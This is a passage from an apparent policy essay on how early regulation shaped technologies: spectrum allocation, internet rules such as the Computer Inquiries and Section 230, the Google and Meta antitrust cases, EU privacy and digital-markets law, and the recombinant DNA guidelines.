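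Gregory Rosston, then an economist at the FCC, raised a more damaging objection. A handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991. Hausman's own method spreads the price of a handset over three years, which comes to $72 a month in 1983, more than the average subscriber's monthly service bill in the 1990s. Handsets might have been cheaper by 1983 if the market had started earlier, but an assumed price only 50 per cent higher still looks too low. Rosston added that an earlier decision would probably have created a monopoly, so the delay allowed some competition.

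Japan started cellular service in 1979 and the Nordic countries in 1981, and they also assigned frequencies administratively. Officials who assign frequencies can therefore move faster than the FCC did, which also suggests that ten years is too high an estimate of the delay. Much of the American trouble came from AT&T's monopoly, which made the choice of operator contentious. Selling the frequencies would not have settled whether AT&T could bid, and bidders would not have known what the frequencies were worth. In the early 1980s AT&T predicted about a million cellular subscribers in 1999, but there were 42 million by the end of 1996.

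It seems that the delay cost tens of billions of dollars, and that the 1927 method caused some of it. Under Coase's system, a company could at least have bought idle television frequencies and started without waiting for officials to agree on the best use and user. After 1981, hearings and lotteries added to the delay, since the second operator in most large cities started a year or two after the first.

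### Were the courts already solving the problem?

Hazlett thinks ordinary law could deal with radio interference in 1926, which would remove one good reason for Congress to act early. In his account, the rule of first use kept order until Hoover stopped enforcing it, and the courts were beginning to enforce it in his place. The *Chicago Tribune* ran a station that had used the same wavelength since December 1925 and, according to Moultry, had more than 500,000 listeners. When another station moved to a nearby frequency, the newspaper sued. In November 1926, in *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc.*, an Illinois court ordered the other station to stay at least 50 kilocycles away, on the principle that the *Tribune* had acquired a right by using the frequency first.

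Congress reacted against rights of this kind. In December it passed a resolution denying private claims to frequencies. Senator Clarence Dill, a main author of the Radio Act, later wrote that the aim was "to prevent private ownership of wave lengths".

The reply is that one trial court in Illinois could not have settled the matter for the whole country. Its ruling did not bind courts in other states, and at night broadcasts could interfere with stations hundreds of miles away. Judges would have had to agree on a common rule, case by case, while new stations kept opening. The historian Hugh Aitken, quoted in *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003), calls a national solution "a heavy burden to place on a single decision in a single state court", though he accepts that Oak Leaves might have become an important precedent. Charlotte Twight adds that Congress had started work on the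 legislation months before the ruling. Kirkpatrick, unlike Hazlett, describes interference as growing worse throughout the 1920s, starting well before Hoover gave up.

The reply is convincing about the courts, but it does not justify the method Congress chose. Coase's argument did not depend on judges working out the rules by themselves. A federal law could have recorded existing users' rights, enforced them nationally and let owners sell them.

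Moss and Fein offer a better defence of the act. They find that members of Congress understood the property option and rejected it because they feared that a few companies would buy up the airwaves and control political speech. A reader unhappy with a newspaper could start a rival, but nobody could start a station once the frequencies were taken. Moss and Fein compare selling frequencies to selling votes, which a market could also allocate to whoever wanted them most. This is a serious reason to restrict ownership of broadcasting, but a much weaker reason to give licences away, and it hardly applies to telephones. The act also did not produce much diversity, since the commission gave clear national frequencies to 24 powerful stations, and 21 of them belonged to or joined the networks.

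### What officials still assign

Auctions are now the usual way to award new commercial wireless licences in the United States. Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2009), in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, estimate that auctions have averted about $17 billion in losses, but say policy still falls well short of the property rights Coase wanted. Officials generally decide what each band is for, then auction the right to use it.

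There is no single figure for the share of spectrum still under administrative assignment, since an auction can choose a band's user while officials assign its use. If assigned uses are counted, the share is very high. GAO (2026) reports that officials have already allocated nearly all usable spectrum to federal agencies or other users. American Compass' *U.S. Needs More Commercial Spectrum to Lead on AI and Reindustrialization* (2026), an advocacy brief that draws on wireless industry material, says the federal government controls 60 per cent of the frequencies from 3 to 8.4 gigahertz, which are especially useful for mobile networks. Government users such as the armed forces did not buy these frequencies at auction.

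Some bands have neither an owner nor an assigned user. In 1985 the FCC let low-power devices use several of these bands without individual licences, and Wi-Fi later developed there. ITIF's *Coase and WiFi* (2015) argues that Coase's reasoning also supports unlicensed use, because he objected mainly to officials choosing users. For short-range devices that rarely interfere, selling exclusive rights could cost more than it is worth.

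Congress can also withdraw the FCC's power to auction spectrum. That power lapsed in March 2023, and Congress restored it in 2025 until September 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Spectrum Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law*. The new law excludes the 3.1–3.45 and 7.4–8.4 gigahertz bands, which make up a quarter of the range that American Compass describes. The first auction after the lapse raised $3.57 billion for 200 licences and ended in June 2026 (FCC 2026).

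In its next spectrum auction, the FCC (2026) plans to sell 160 megahertz that satellite companies use. Winning bidders will pay those companies' moving costs plus an incentive to leave quickly. The companies estimate that relocating will cost $4.33 billion (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Sets Upper C-band Auction Schedule*). Bidding starts on 27 April 2027, and mobile services can begin in the largest markets in December 2030.

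## Network effects and the lightly regulated internet

People who want governments to leave new technologies alone usually cite the internet. In 2017, when the FCC repealed its rules against internet providers blocking or slowing traffic, its *Restoring Internet Freedom* order credited a "light-touch" approach with letting the internet "develop and thrive for nearly two decades". *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that a model like the internet's may also suit AI that poses minimal risks.

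The internet developed with few rules of its own, but two early rules were in place while it was spreading to households. The FCC restricted an established monopoly by stopping telephone companies from controlling the businesses that ran on their lines. Congress had also passed a permissive rule that shielded websites from lawsuits over what their users posted.

### The Computer Inquiries

In the 1960s companies began selling access to distant computers over telephone lines. They depended on the telephone companies, which could have sold the same service and restricted their rivals' access to lines. The FCC addressed this risk in three proceedings, the Computer Inquiries, which began in 1966, 1976 and 1985.

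Cannon (2003), in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries*, explains that in the first inquiry the FCC tried to distinguish computers that ran the telephone network from computers at the ends of the lines that processed customers' data. Telephone companies could offer data processing only through a separate company, and the 1956 consent decree barred AT&T from offering it at all. The distinction soon failed because the same computer could do both jobs.

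The second inquiry instead divided services into basic and enhanced. The FCC kept regulating basic services, which carried a customer's information unchanged. It left enhanced services, which stored or processed the information, almost entirely unregulated. Telephone companies had to sell basic lines to enhanced-service firms on the same terms as to their own subsidiaries. The third inquiry kept these categories but replaced the requirement for separate subsidiaries with equal-access rules.

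Cannon's *Where Internet Service Providers and Telephone Companies Compete* also covers the exemption of enhanced-service firms, from 1983, from access charges, the per-minute fees that long-distance companies paid to local ones. Because of the exemption, an internet provider could rent ordinary business lines, attach modems and let customers stay connected for hours on a local call, which cost nothing extra in most of the United States. Thousands of small providers had opened by the late 1990s.

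Cannon concludes that the FCC may not have "invented the Internet" but certainly contributed to its success. That seems right, though nobody can say how much, since the United States also had a publicly funded research network and cheap home computers. The inquiries are a good example of early rules that were easy to correct. The FCC regulated the telephone companies, whose behaviour it already knew, so it did not have to predict what people would do with computers. When its first categories stopped working, it replaced them within about a decade.

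The FCC dropped most of these duties for broadband in 2005, in its *Appropriate Framework for Broadband Access to the Internet over Wireline Facilities*. Telephone companies no longer had to sell rival internet providers access to their broadband lines, and cable companies had never had to. Most of the independent providers gradually disappeared, leaving many households with a choice between one cable company and one telephone company. The "light-touch" years thus include a period when the FCC made telephone companies share their lines, and customers had the most providers to choose from during that period.

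### Section 230

In 1991 a federal court ruled that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it carried, because it did not review what it published. Four years later a New York court held that a rival, Prodigy, could be liable for an anonymous post accusing a brokerage of fraud, because Prodigy did moderate its message boards. A company that tried to remove harmful posts therefore faced more legal risk than one that ignored them.

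Two members of Congress, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 to reverse this. It became law in February 1996 as part of the Telecommunications Act. Its first provision bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what somebody else posts there, and its second protects websites that remove material in good faith. The law does not shield websites from federal criminal law or copyright claims. In 1997 an appeals court held that it protected America Online even after a man had told the company about false posts that were bringing him threatening phone calls. The European Union chose a narrower rule in 2000, under which a host that knows about illegal material must act or lose its protection.

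Section 230 preceded Google by two years and Facebook by eight. It let a new company host reviews, videos and discussions by millions of strangers without checking the material first or keeping a large legal fund. How much of the industry exists because of the law is uncertain. Europe, under its narrower rule, has plenty of forums and review sites but no company the size of Facebook, though differences in capital and market size could also explain that.

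The burden fell on people who were harmed and had nobody else to sue. In one case, a man's former partner set up fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr, and more than a thousand men came to his home and workplace looking for sex. The courts dismissed his suit against Grindr in 2018 and 2019.

By 2020 both main presidential candidates wanted to repeal Section 230, but for different reasons. Democrats mostly complained that companies left up too much harmful material, and Republicans that they took down too much conservative opinion. A replacement that satisfied one party would have made the other's complaint worse. Congress has so far passed only one significant exception, for sex trafficking, in 2018. Disagreement among the critics has helped to preserve the law, whereas with railway rate regulation the beneficiaries blocked repeal.

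The law's defenders have changed too. In 1996 they were mainly online services such as America Online. Large platforms still benefit from the law, and their trade associations still defend it. But in 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Congress that big platforms should have to earn the protection by showing that they have systems for removing unlawful content. Facebook already had such systems, while a small rival would have had to build them. Some of the most committed defenders are now campaign groups. Fight for the Future's *Bad Internet Bills* asks people to oppose repeal, arguing that it would give President Trump more power to censor. The Free Speech Coalition's *Sunset Section 230 Act* calls supporters of repeal "pro-censorship groups".

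In December 2025 Senators Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) with eight co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment so that people harmed online could sue, according to the Office of Senator Dick Durbin's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025). Supporters expect that a fixed repeal date would force the companies to negotiate over a replacement. A House bill from Harriet Hageman would end the law sooner, at the end of December 2026, as California Insider reports. Section 230 never had an expiry date, unlike the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which Congress passed two years later.

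Neither bill has made much progress. Quiver Quantitative's bill tracker, *S. 3546*, lists no action on the Senate bill since it was referred to committee on the day it was introduced, and both bills lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Richard Blumenthal, a co-sponsor, told Medill, a student news service, that his children's safety bill had stronger support. The House passed its own children's online safety bill in June, but the Senate has a competing version, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

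Courts have moved faster than Congress. In 2024 a federal appeals court let a mother sue TikTok over a video of a choking "challenge" that its algorithm had recommended to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. The judges reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech. In August 2026 another appeals court held that Section 230 is a defence against liability and does not prevent a suit from proceeding. In *section 230*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, Masnick and Beadon object that the law was valuable mainly because it ended bad cases early. They have a point about small websites, which may not be able to afford a case they would eventually win. Large platforms can pay for years of litigation, so the change may weaken the law's protection most for small websites, which worry critics least.

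### Defaults and data in search

Google handled 80 per cent of American searches by 2009 and nearly 90 per cent by 2020. A search engine's network effect comes through data, rather than from people needing to use the same service as their friends, as with telephones. The engine records which results people click and how quickly they return, and uses this to rank pages better. Better results attract users, more users attract advertisers, and the revenue pays for improvements.

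Google also spent the revenue on default contracts. In 2005, worried that Yahoo might replace it in Apple's Safari browser, it began paying Apple a share of its advertising revenue to be the only default search engine there. Similar contracts followed with phone makers and mobile networks. According to the trial court's findings, as given in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), Google paid $26.3 billion for these contracts in 2021, almost four times all its other search costs combined. About half of American searches went through places the contracts covered, and another 20 per cent went through Google's Chrome browser where users had installed it themselves.

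A rival could not easily outbid Google, even for one contract. Suppose Google earns $10 from a batch of searches and a smaller rival, with fewer advertisers and less data, earns $6. If Google gives Apple half, the rival must give Apple $5 of its $6 to match the offer. If it loses the contract, it also misses out on data that might have raised its earnings. The court found that Google trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of data, which Microsoft's Bing would have needed over 17 years to collect. Neeva, a search engine founded by a former Google executive, raised enough money to build its own index and could answer 60 per cent of queries by itself, but it closed within four years because it could not reach users.

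The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, had a chance to act earlier. It investigated Google from 2011 and closed the inquiry in January 2013 without suing. Documents that Politico published in 2021 show that the agency had evidence about the exclusive mobile contracts, and that its economists expected people to keep searching mainly on desktop computers. Most searches later moved to phones, where Google's share reached almost 95 per cent. The case illustrates Collingridge's dilemma, because the agency made its decision before it could reliably predict how the market would develop.

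### The Google search case

The Justice Department and eleven states sued Google in October 2020. After a ten-week trial, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that the company had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside the results. He found the violation in Google's exclusive contracts, which kept rivals from the data and customers they needed to compete, and did not object to Google having built the best engine.

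He set out the remedies in September 2025 and entered final judgment that December. They last six years, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Google may still pay to be the default, but Apple and the others must be free to change the default every year and to choose different engines for different modes, such as private browsing. Google must give qualified competitors a one-time copy of part of its search index and some of its data on user behaviour. For five years it must also supply them with search results and advertisements. A competitor may use Google's results for at most 40 per cent of its queries in the first year, and the limit then falls, to give competitors a reason to build their own engines.

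The government had also asked the judge to make Google sell Chrome and to ban its payments to be the default search engine. He refused both. He accepted that phone makers and browsers would tend to stay with Google because it could pay more, but he feared that banning the payments would hurt the companies receiving them. Apple alone received $20 billion in 2022, and the payments helped to persuade it not to build a search engine. River ports and truckers acquired a similar stake in American railway regulation, but the dependence on Google's payments came from private contracts.

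Google gave notice of appeal on 16 January 2026 and asked the court to suspend the ruling during the appeal (Bloomberg, *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search*, 2026). The government and the states cross-appealed on 3 February (Berg, *DOJ, AGs Lodge Cross-Appeal Over Google Search Remedies*, 2026). The Justice Department now wants the ban on payments but no longer seeks the sale of Chrome. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), but the court had not set a date by late October. They are also arguing in the lower court about how to carry out the remedies.

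Google argues that it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. On this view, Apple and the browser maker Mozilla chose Google because it gave their users the best results and earned them the most money. Economists are divided. Monika Schnitzer, who co-wrote the study of the AT&T break-up, signed the *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports the government. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Brief of Law & Economics Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026) supports Google.

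A field experiment supports parts of both arguments. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues asked some American Google users to choose a search engine. Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points, which suggests that most people who use Google would pick it anyway. They paid others to use Bing for two weeks, and a third of those who accepted wanted to keep it afterwards, so some of the preference for Google came from never having tried anything else. When they changed people's default to Bing, many did not switch back. They also estimated from Bing's data that giving it Google's click data would change market shares very little. If that is right, one of the main remedies may achieve little even if it survives the appeal.

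### Facebook's acquisitions and TikTok

Facebook had a direct network effect, since people joined because their friends had. It opened to the general public in 2006 and had almost 850 million monthly users by the end of 2011. When smaller networks grew on phones, Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. Zuckerberg had written in a 2008 email that "it is better to buy than compete". The FTC reviewed both purchases and let them proceed.

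In December 2020 the FTC sued to undo them. It argued that Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, had held a monopoly in "personal social networking" since 2011, with Snapchat and a tiny app called MeWe as its only competitors. Judge James Boasberg rejected the argument in November 2025. His reasoning, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), depends on one point about the law and one about the market.

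The FTC Act let the agency seek an order only against a violation that was happening or about to happen, so the FTC had to show that Meta was a monopoly in 2025. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the judge did not have to decide whether Meta was a monopoly when it bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014.

By 2025 Americans spent only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook, and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram, looking at posts from friends. They mostly watched short videos by strangers that an algorithm chose, as on TikTok, which had arrived in the United States in 2018. Meta added Reels, a near-copy of TikTok, to Instagram in 2020 and spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024.

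The judge's preferred evidence was an experiment by the economist John List, an expert witness for Meta. List tracked the phones of 6,000 people and paid some of them $4 for each hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram over four weeks. Those he paid cut their use by about two-thirds. He then divided each app's share of the freed time by its share of their time before the experiment. A ratio of 1 would mean that an app had gained time only in proportion to its earlier use. For people who cut back on Instagram, the ratios were 2.7 for TikTok, 2.5 for YouTube, 2.4 for Facebook and 2.1 for Snapchat, and no other app was much above 1. The judge inferred that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the same market as Meta's apps. Meta's share of users' time in that market was about 30 per cent, or 54 per cent if YouTube was excluded, and he thought neither was enough for a monopoly.

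The FTC's objection is an old one in antitrust, known as the cellophane fallacy. In 1956, the Supreme Court decided that the maker of cellophane had no monopoly because customers could switch to other wrappings. Critics replied that a monopolist raises its price until customers start to look elsewhere, so the existence of substitutes at that price proves little. If Meta had already filled its apps with as many advertisements as users would tolerate, people might turn to TikTok even though it was a poor replacement for seeing their friends. Boasberg rejected the argument, and the size of the shift to TikTok supports him. The FTC was still pursuing its appeal in October 2026, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

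| | Google search | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct in dispute | Default payments from 2005 | Purchases in 2012 and 2014 |
| Early official review | FTC closed its inquiry in 2013 | FTC let both purchases proceed |
| Suit | October 2020 | December 2020 |
| Ruling | Illegal monopoly, August 2024 | No current monopoly, November 2025 |
| Remedy | Data sharing and limits on contracts | None |
| Appeal | By both sides | By the FTC |

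### Slow law or self-correcting markets?

The Google case is the better evidence that legal correction is slow. Google still pays for defaults six years after the suit and 15 years after the FTC began its inquiry. But the trial court took about five years to reach judgment, less than the seven that AT&T took to settle. The cases differ more in what followed. AT&T was broken up, while the Justice Department and the FTC have lost all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

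Liebowitz and Margolis could fairly cite the Meta case in support of their view. TikTok, a newcomer with a better product, took users from a company with billions of them, without help from a regulator. Its algorithm did not depend on who users' friends were, so the network effect that protected Facebook mattered much less. The FTC had defined the market in its case around the part of Meta's business that was shrinking.

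TikTok was an unusual newcomer, though. Its owner, ByteDance, had grown large in China, where the government had blocked Facebook since 2009. ByteDance entered the American market partly by buying Musical.ly, an app already popular with American teenagers, in 2017. A start-up without that money might have ended as Neeva did. The correction also depended on governments allowing TikTok to operate. After India banned it in 2020, List compared Indian usage with a weighted average of other countries that had followed the same trend before the ban. Nine months later, Indians were spending over 60 per cent more time on Facebook, while usage in the comparison group had not changed. Time on Instagram had risen 150 per cent in India and about 25 per cent in the comparison group. In 2024 Congress voted to ban TikTok in the United States too unless ByteDance sold it.

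Competition from TikTok gave users an alternative but did not undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and three very large companies hold most of the market. By the measures used for the telephone, the fault lasted from 2012 until around 2020, when TikTok became a serious rival, and it was only partly corrected.

Mehta refused the ban on payments partly because companies that make AI chatbots now had the money to compete for defaults, so he was relying on the market to correct some of the harm. The Justice Department replies that Google could use its monopoly profits to shut them out as well. The FTC lost its case against Meta partly because it waited. Boasberg remarked that he had not mentioned TikTok in his rulings on the first motions to dismiss, in 2021 and 2022. A market can change enough to defeat a lawsuit before it is decided, whether or not the original harm has been repaired.

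### Europe's privacy law and the Digital Markets Act

The European Union has regulated the same companies more heavily. Its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect on 25 May 2018 and requires a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. It applies to both small and large firms, and fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, measures how the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, affected competition. Most websites load tools from outside companies, known as vendors, that place advertisements, count visitors or host videos. The economists recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for EU visitors, before the law took effect and repeatedly afterwards. One week after the law took effect, the sites were using 15 per cent fewer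 vendors, and concentration among the vendors had risen by 17 per cent.

The measure of concentration adds up the squares of the vendors' market shares. Four equal vendors score 2,500 (4 × 25²). If websites drop one and keep three, the score rises to about 3,333, even though the websites share data with fewer companies. Something like this happened after May 2018. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, especially Google and Facebook, probably because a website could be liable for a vendor's mistakes and trusted the big companies to comply. Most of the increase in concentration came from vendors that use personal data.

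By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and their concentration had both returned to about their earlier levels in the market as a whole, perhaps because websites saw that regulators were imposing few fines. The increase in concentration persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. The study compares the same websites before and after one date, so other events that summer could explain some of the change, but a shift this large in a single week is hard to attribute to anything else.

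The effect on new products may have lasted longer. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. After the law took effect, about a third of the apps disappeared and launches of new ones fell by half. A rule that costs every firm about the same to follow burdens the smallest firms most, so it can strengthen the leading firms in a concentrated market.

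The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which the EU adopted in 2022, avoids this by exempting small firms. It applies to "gatekeepers", usually defined as firms with an EU turnover of €7.5 billion or a market value of €75 billion, together with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. It is therefore a trigger-based rule, though several companies had long since passed the thresholds when the EU wrote it. The first six gatekeepers, including Google, Apple and Meta, had to comply from March 2024. They must let users change defaults easily and may not favour their own services in rankings. Large messaging services must also connect with smaller ones that ask, much as Gabel wished American telephone companies had done before 1907.

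The effects so far have been small. Apple and Google now have to show many users a list of browsers to choose from, and Mozilla reported that daily use of Firefox on iPhones roughly doubled in Germany and France, though from a very low base. Google still handles around 90 per cent of European searches. WhatsApp opened to its first outside messaging services, two little-known apps, in late 2025. Meta held back Threads in Europe for five months and Apple delayed some AI features there, both citing the rules.

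Enforcement has been quicker than in the American courts. In April 2025, thirteen months after the duties began, the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for stopping app makers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. It fined Meta €200 million for making users choose between personalised advertising and a monthly fee. Boasberg found that fewer than 0.01 per cent of users had chosen to pay, and took this as a sign that people hardly mind advertisements. The Commission concluded that users lacked a real choice, because Meta offered no free version that used less of their data.

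The DMA also requires Google to share search data with rivals, as the American judgment now does. The search engine DuckDuckGo complained in 2024 that Google's method of anonymizing the data would remove about 99 per cent of queries, including the rare ones that small engines most need. In January 2026, almost two years after the duty took effect, the Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must share.

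## Approval procedures and genetic engineering

Genetic engineering came under three kinds of early rule within about fifteen years. In 1976 the main American funder of biomedical research issued guidelines for laboratories. In 1986 the White House applied existing farm, food and pesticide laws to the new products. In 1990 the European Community passed a law requiring approval for each genetically modified organism (GMO) before anyone could release or sell it. The rule-makers worked with the same technique and much the same evidence, so the comparison is fairer than most. Vermeer suggests that AI that is easy to obtain but may pose great risks could suit a model like the one for genetic engineering, but there were at least three such models, and they fared very differently over time.

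### Asilomar and the containment levels

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join a gene from one species to the DNA of another, a method called recombinant DNA. Typically they cut open a plasmid, a small loop of DNA found in bacteria, inserted the foreign gene and put the loop back into a bacterium, which copied it whenever it divided. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, less than a thousandth of the bacterium's DNA was then foreign. But nobody could yet rule out that a harmless gut bacterium might become dangerous this way and escape from the laboratory.

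In 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. In February 1975, 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the research should go ahead, with precautions matched to its estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the terms. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) first met the day after the conference ended, and NIH issued the committee's guidelines in June 1976.

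The guidelines set four levels of physical containment. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, and P2 added safety cabinets for some operations. In a P3 laboratory, air flowed inwards through the whole room. In P4, scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment, which relied on weakening the organism. EK1 used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For EK2 and EK3, researchers altered K-12 further, for example so that it needed nutrients rarely found outdoors or died in sunlight, and had to send data on its survival to NIH. The guidelines required a combination of physical and biological containment for each kind of experiment they allowed, and banned a few kinds.

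NIH could enforce the guidelines only by withholding money. Other federal agencies adopted them for the research they funded, and most companies followed them voluntarily. Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further in 1976, when its city council stopped P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents heard more than 75 hours of testimony. The board, which included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few additions, and the council agreed in February 1977.

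### How the guidelines changed

The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA hardly changed in their first two and a half years. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they were "practically frozen" while the science moved on. He thought they needed revising within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the *E. coli* strain K-12 was to cause an epidemic. NIH promised frequent revision in the 1976 text but gave no procedure for it. It therefore had to work out how much notice and consultation a change required while dealing with two lawsuits, an environmental impact statement and possible legislation in Congress.

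In June 1977, participants at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn K-12 into a pathogen. NIH then took another eighteen months to revise its guidelines. It published a draft, held a two-day hearing, consulted specialists on viruses and plant diseases, published a second draft, received 170 letters and held another hearing. The new guidelines took effect in January 1979, about two years after Fredrickson saw the need for them.

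The most important addition to the revised NIH guidelines was a procedure for amending them. Anyone could propose an amendment. NIH published it at least 30 days before a committee meeting, the committee discussed it in public and voted, and a single official made the final decision. NIH also enlarged the committee from 14 scientists and two laymen to 25 members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, ethics or public health. Amendments followed about every three months.

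Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982), written for Congress, lists the main changes to the guidelines. In January 1980 NIH lowered the containment levels for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the strain then used in about 80 per cent of all recombinant DNA studies. It relaxed other requirements that November, and in July 1981 it exempted most K-12 work, five years after the guidelines first appeared. NIH-funded experiments supplied part of the evidence for these changes.

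In April 1981, shortly before the K-12 exemption, the committee discussed a proposal by two of its members, Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, to make the guidelines voluntary. Baltimore had helped to organise Asilomar. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a rival proposal that simplified the guidelines but kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. The vote is some evidence against the suspicion that scientists who regulate themselves will abolish the rules once the public stops watching. The guidelines are still compulsory, and according to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026), certain experiments need approval from both NIH and a local committee before they start.

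The guidelines might easily have become a statute. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, some of which would have licensed laboratories or stopped the research until the risks were assessed. The government's own interagency committee also recommended a law, to cover private companies. Two bills got through committee, but scientists lobbied hard against them and neither reached the floor. If one had passed, exempting K-12 might have needed another act of Congress. The episode also tested only how the procedure loosened rules, since the evidence kept showing that the risks were smaller than people had feared. Nobody knows how quickly the committee responsible for the guidelines would have tightened them if an experiment had gone badly.

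### What Asilomar left out

Scientists often cite Asilomar as a model of responsible self-regulation. Historians have been less impressed, mainly because the organisers confined the discussion to laboratory safety, excluding biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. *A Controversy On Tape*, a German history of the dispute, lists questions that people were already asking, including whether moving genes between species was ethical at all. In 1982 the NIH committee also declined to ban the use of recombinant DNA for weapons, reasoning that a 1972 treaty already did so.

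The Asilomar conference also left out commercial questions. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one early cloning experiment raised public health fears and attracted entrepreneurs. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method less than four months before the conference. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a company could patent a living thing it had engineered.

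The scientists had framed even the safety question in their own terms. *Asilomar Goes Underground* argues that Cambridge's lasting contribution was to treat laboratories as a matter of urban public health, in which neighbours had a say, rather than a matter of national research policy.

The narrow agenda probably helped the guidelines change, because an experiment can settle whether K-12 can survive in the human gut. Experiments can't settle whether a company should own a plant variety or whether people want to eat it. Asilomar's critics are right that the conference avoided the hard questions, which came back when engineered organisms left the laboratory.

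### The American plant-pest test

The 1976 guidelines had barred the release of engineered organisms outdoors. When NIH approved a field test of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost, a federal judge blocked it in 1984 because the agency had not properly studied the environmental effects. The White House responded in 1986 with the Coordinated Framework, which used existing laws to divide the work among three agencies. The Environmental Protection Agency would regulate pesticides, the Food and Drug Administration food, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) risks to plants. According to *Chuck Schumer's Hasty Plan To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, officials hoped to prevent a frightened Congress from passing a harsher law.

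USDA had authority over plant pests, organisms that injure or infect plants. In 1987 its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) wrote rules that made an engineered plant a "regulated article" if it contained DNA from a plant pest or if a plant pest had carried the new DNA into it. Most engineers at the time moved genes into plants with *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants. Their crops therefore came under the rules even though the finished plants could not infect anything.

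A developer who wants to sell such a crop has to petition APHIS and show that it is unlikely to pose a greater pest risk than an ordinary version of the crop. If the petition succeeds, the agency loses all authority over the plant. The pest-risk test does not cover the harm American farmers have complained about most, the spread of weeds resistant to the herbicides that engineered crops can tolerate.

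The plant-pest test was also easy to avoid. In 2011 APHIS decided that it had no power over a herbicide-tolerant lawn grass, because its maker had shot the genes in on metal particles and used no DNA from a pest. In 2016 it reached the same decision about a mushroom that scientists had edited to stop it browning. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026), the Coordinated Framework's stated principle was to regulate products by their characteristics, not by how people made them. In practice, the test depended mostly on how a plant was made.

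APHIS amended the rules six times between 1988 and 2005, adding exemptions and a quicker notification procedure, but kept the test. It proposed replacements in 2008 and 2017 and withdrew both. In 2020 it replaced the rules with the SECURE rule, which exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced and sent others to a review that took 41 days on average.

Farm and environmental groups sued, and in December 2024 a federal judge in California, James Donato, struck the rule down. Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms* gives two reasons for the decision. First, APHIS had said for over a decade that it should regulate engineered plants that might become weeds, then dropped the idea without properly explaining why. Informa Markets' *New court ruling overturns USDA rule on genetic engineering in plants* quotes the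 judge's statement that this was "not an error of a 'technical nature'". Second, APHIS had ignored scientific evidence against its exemption for plants that conventional breeding could also have produced.

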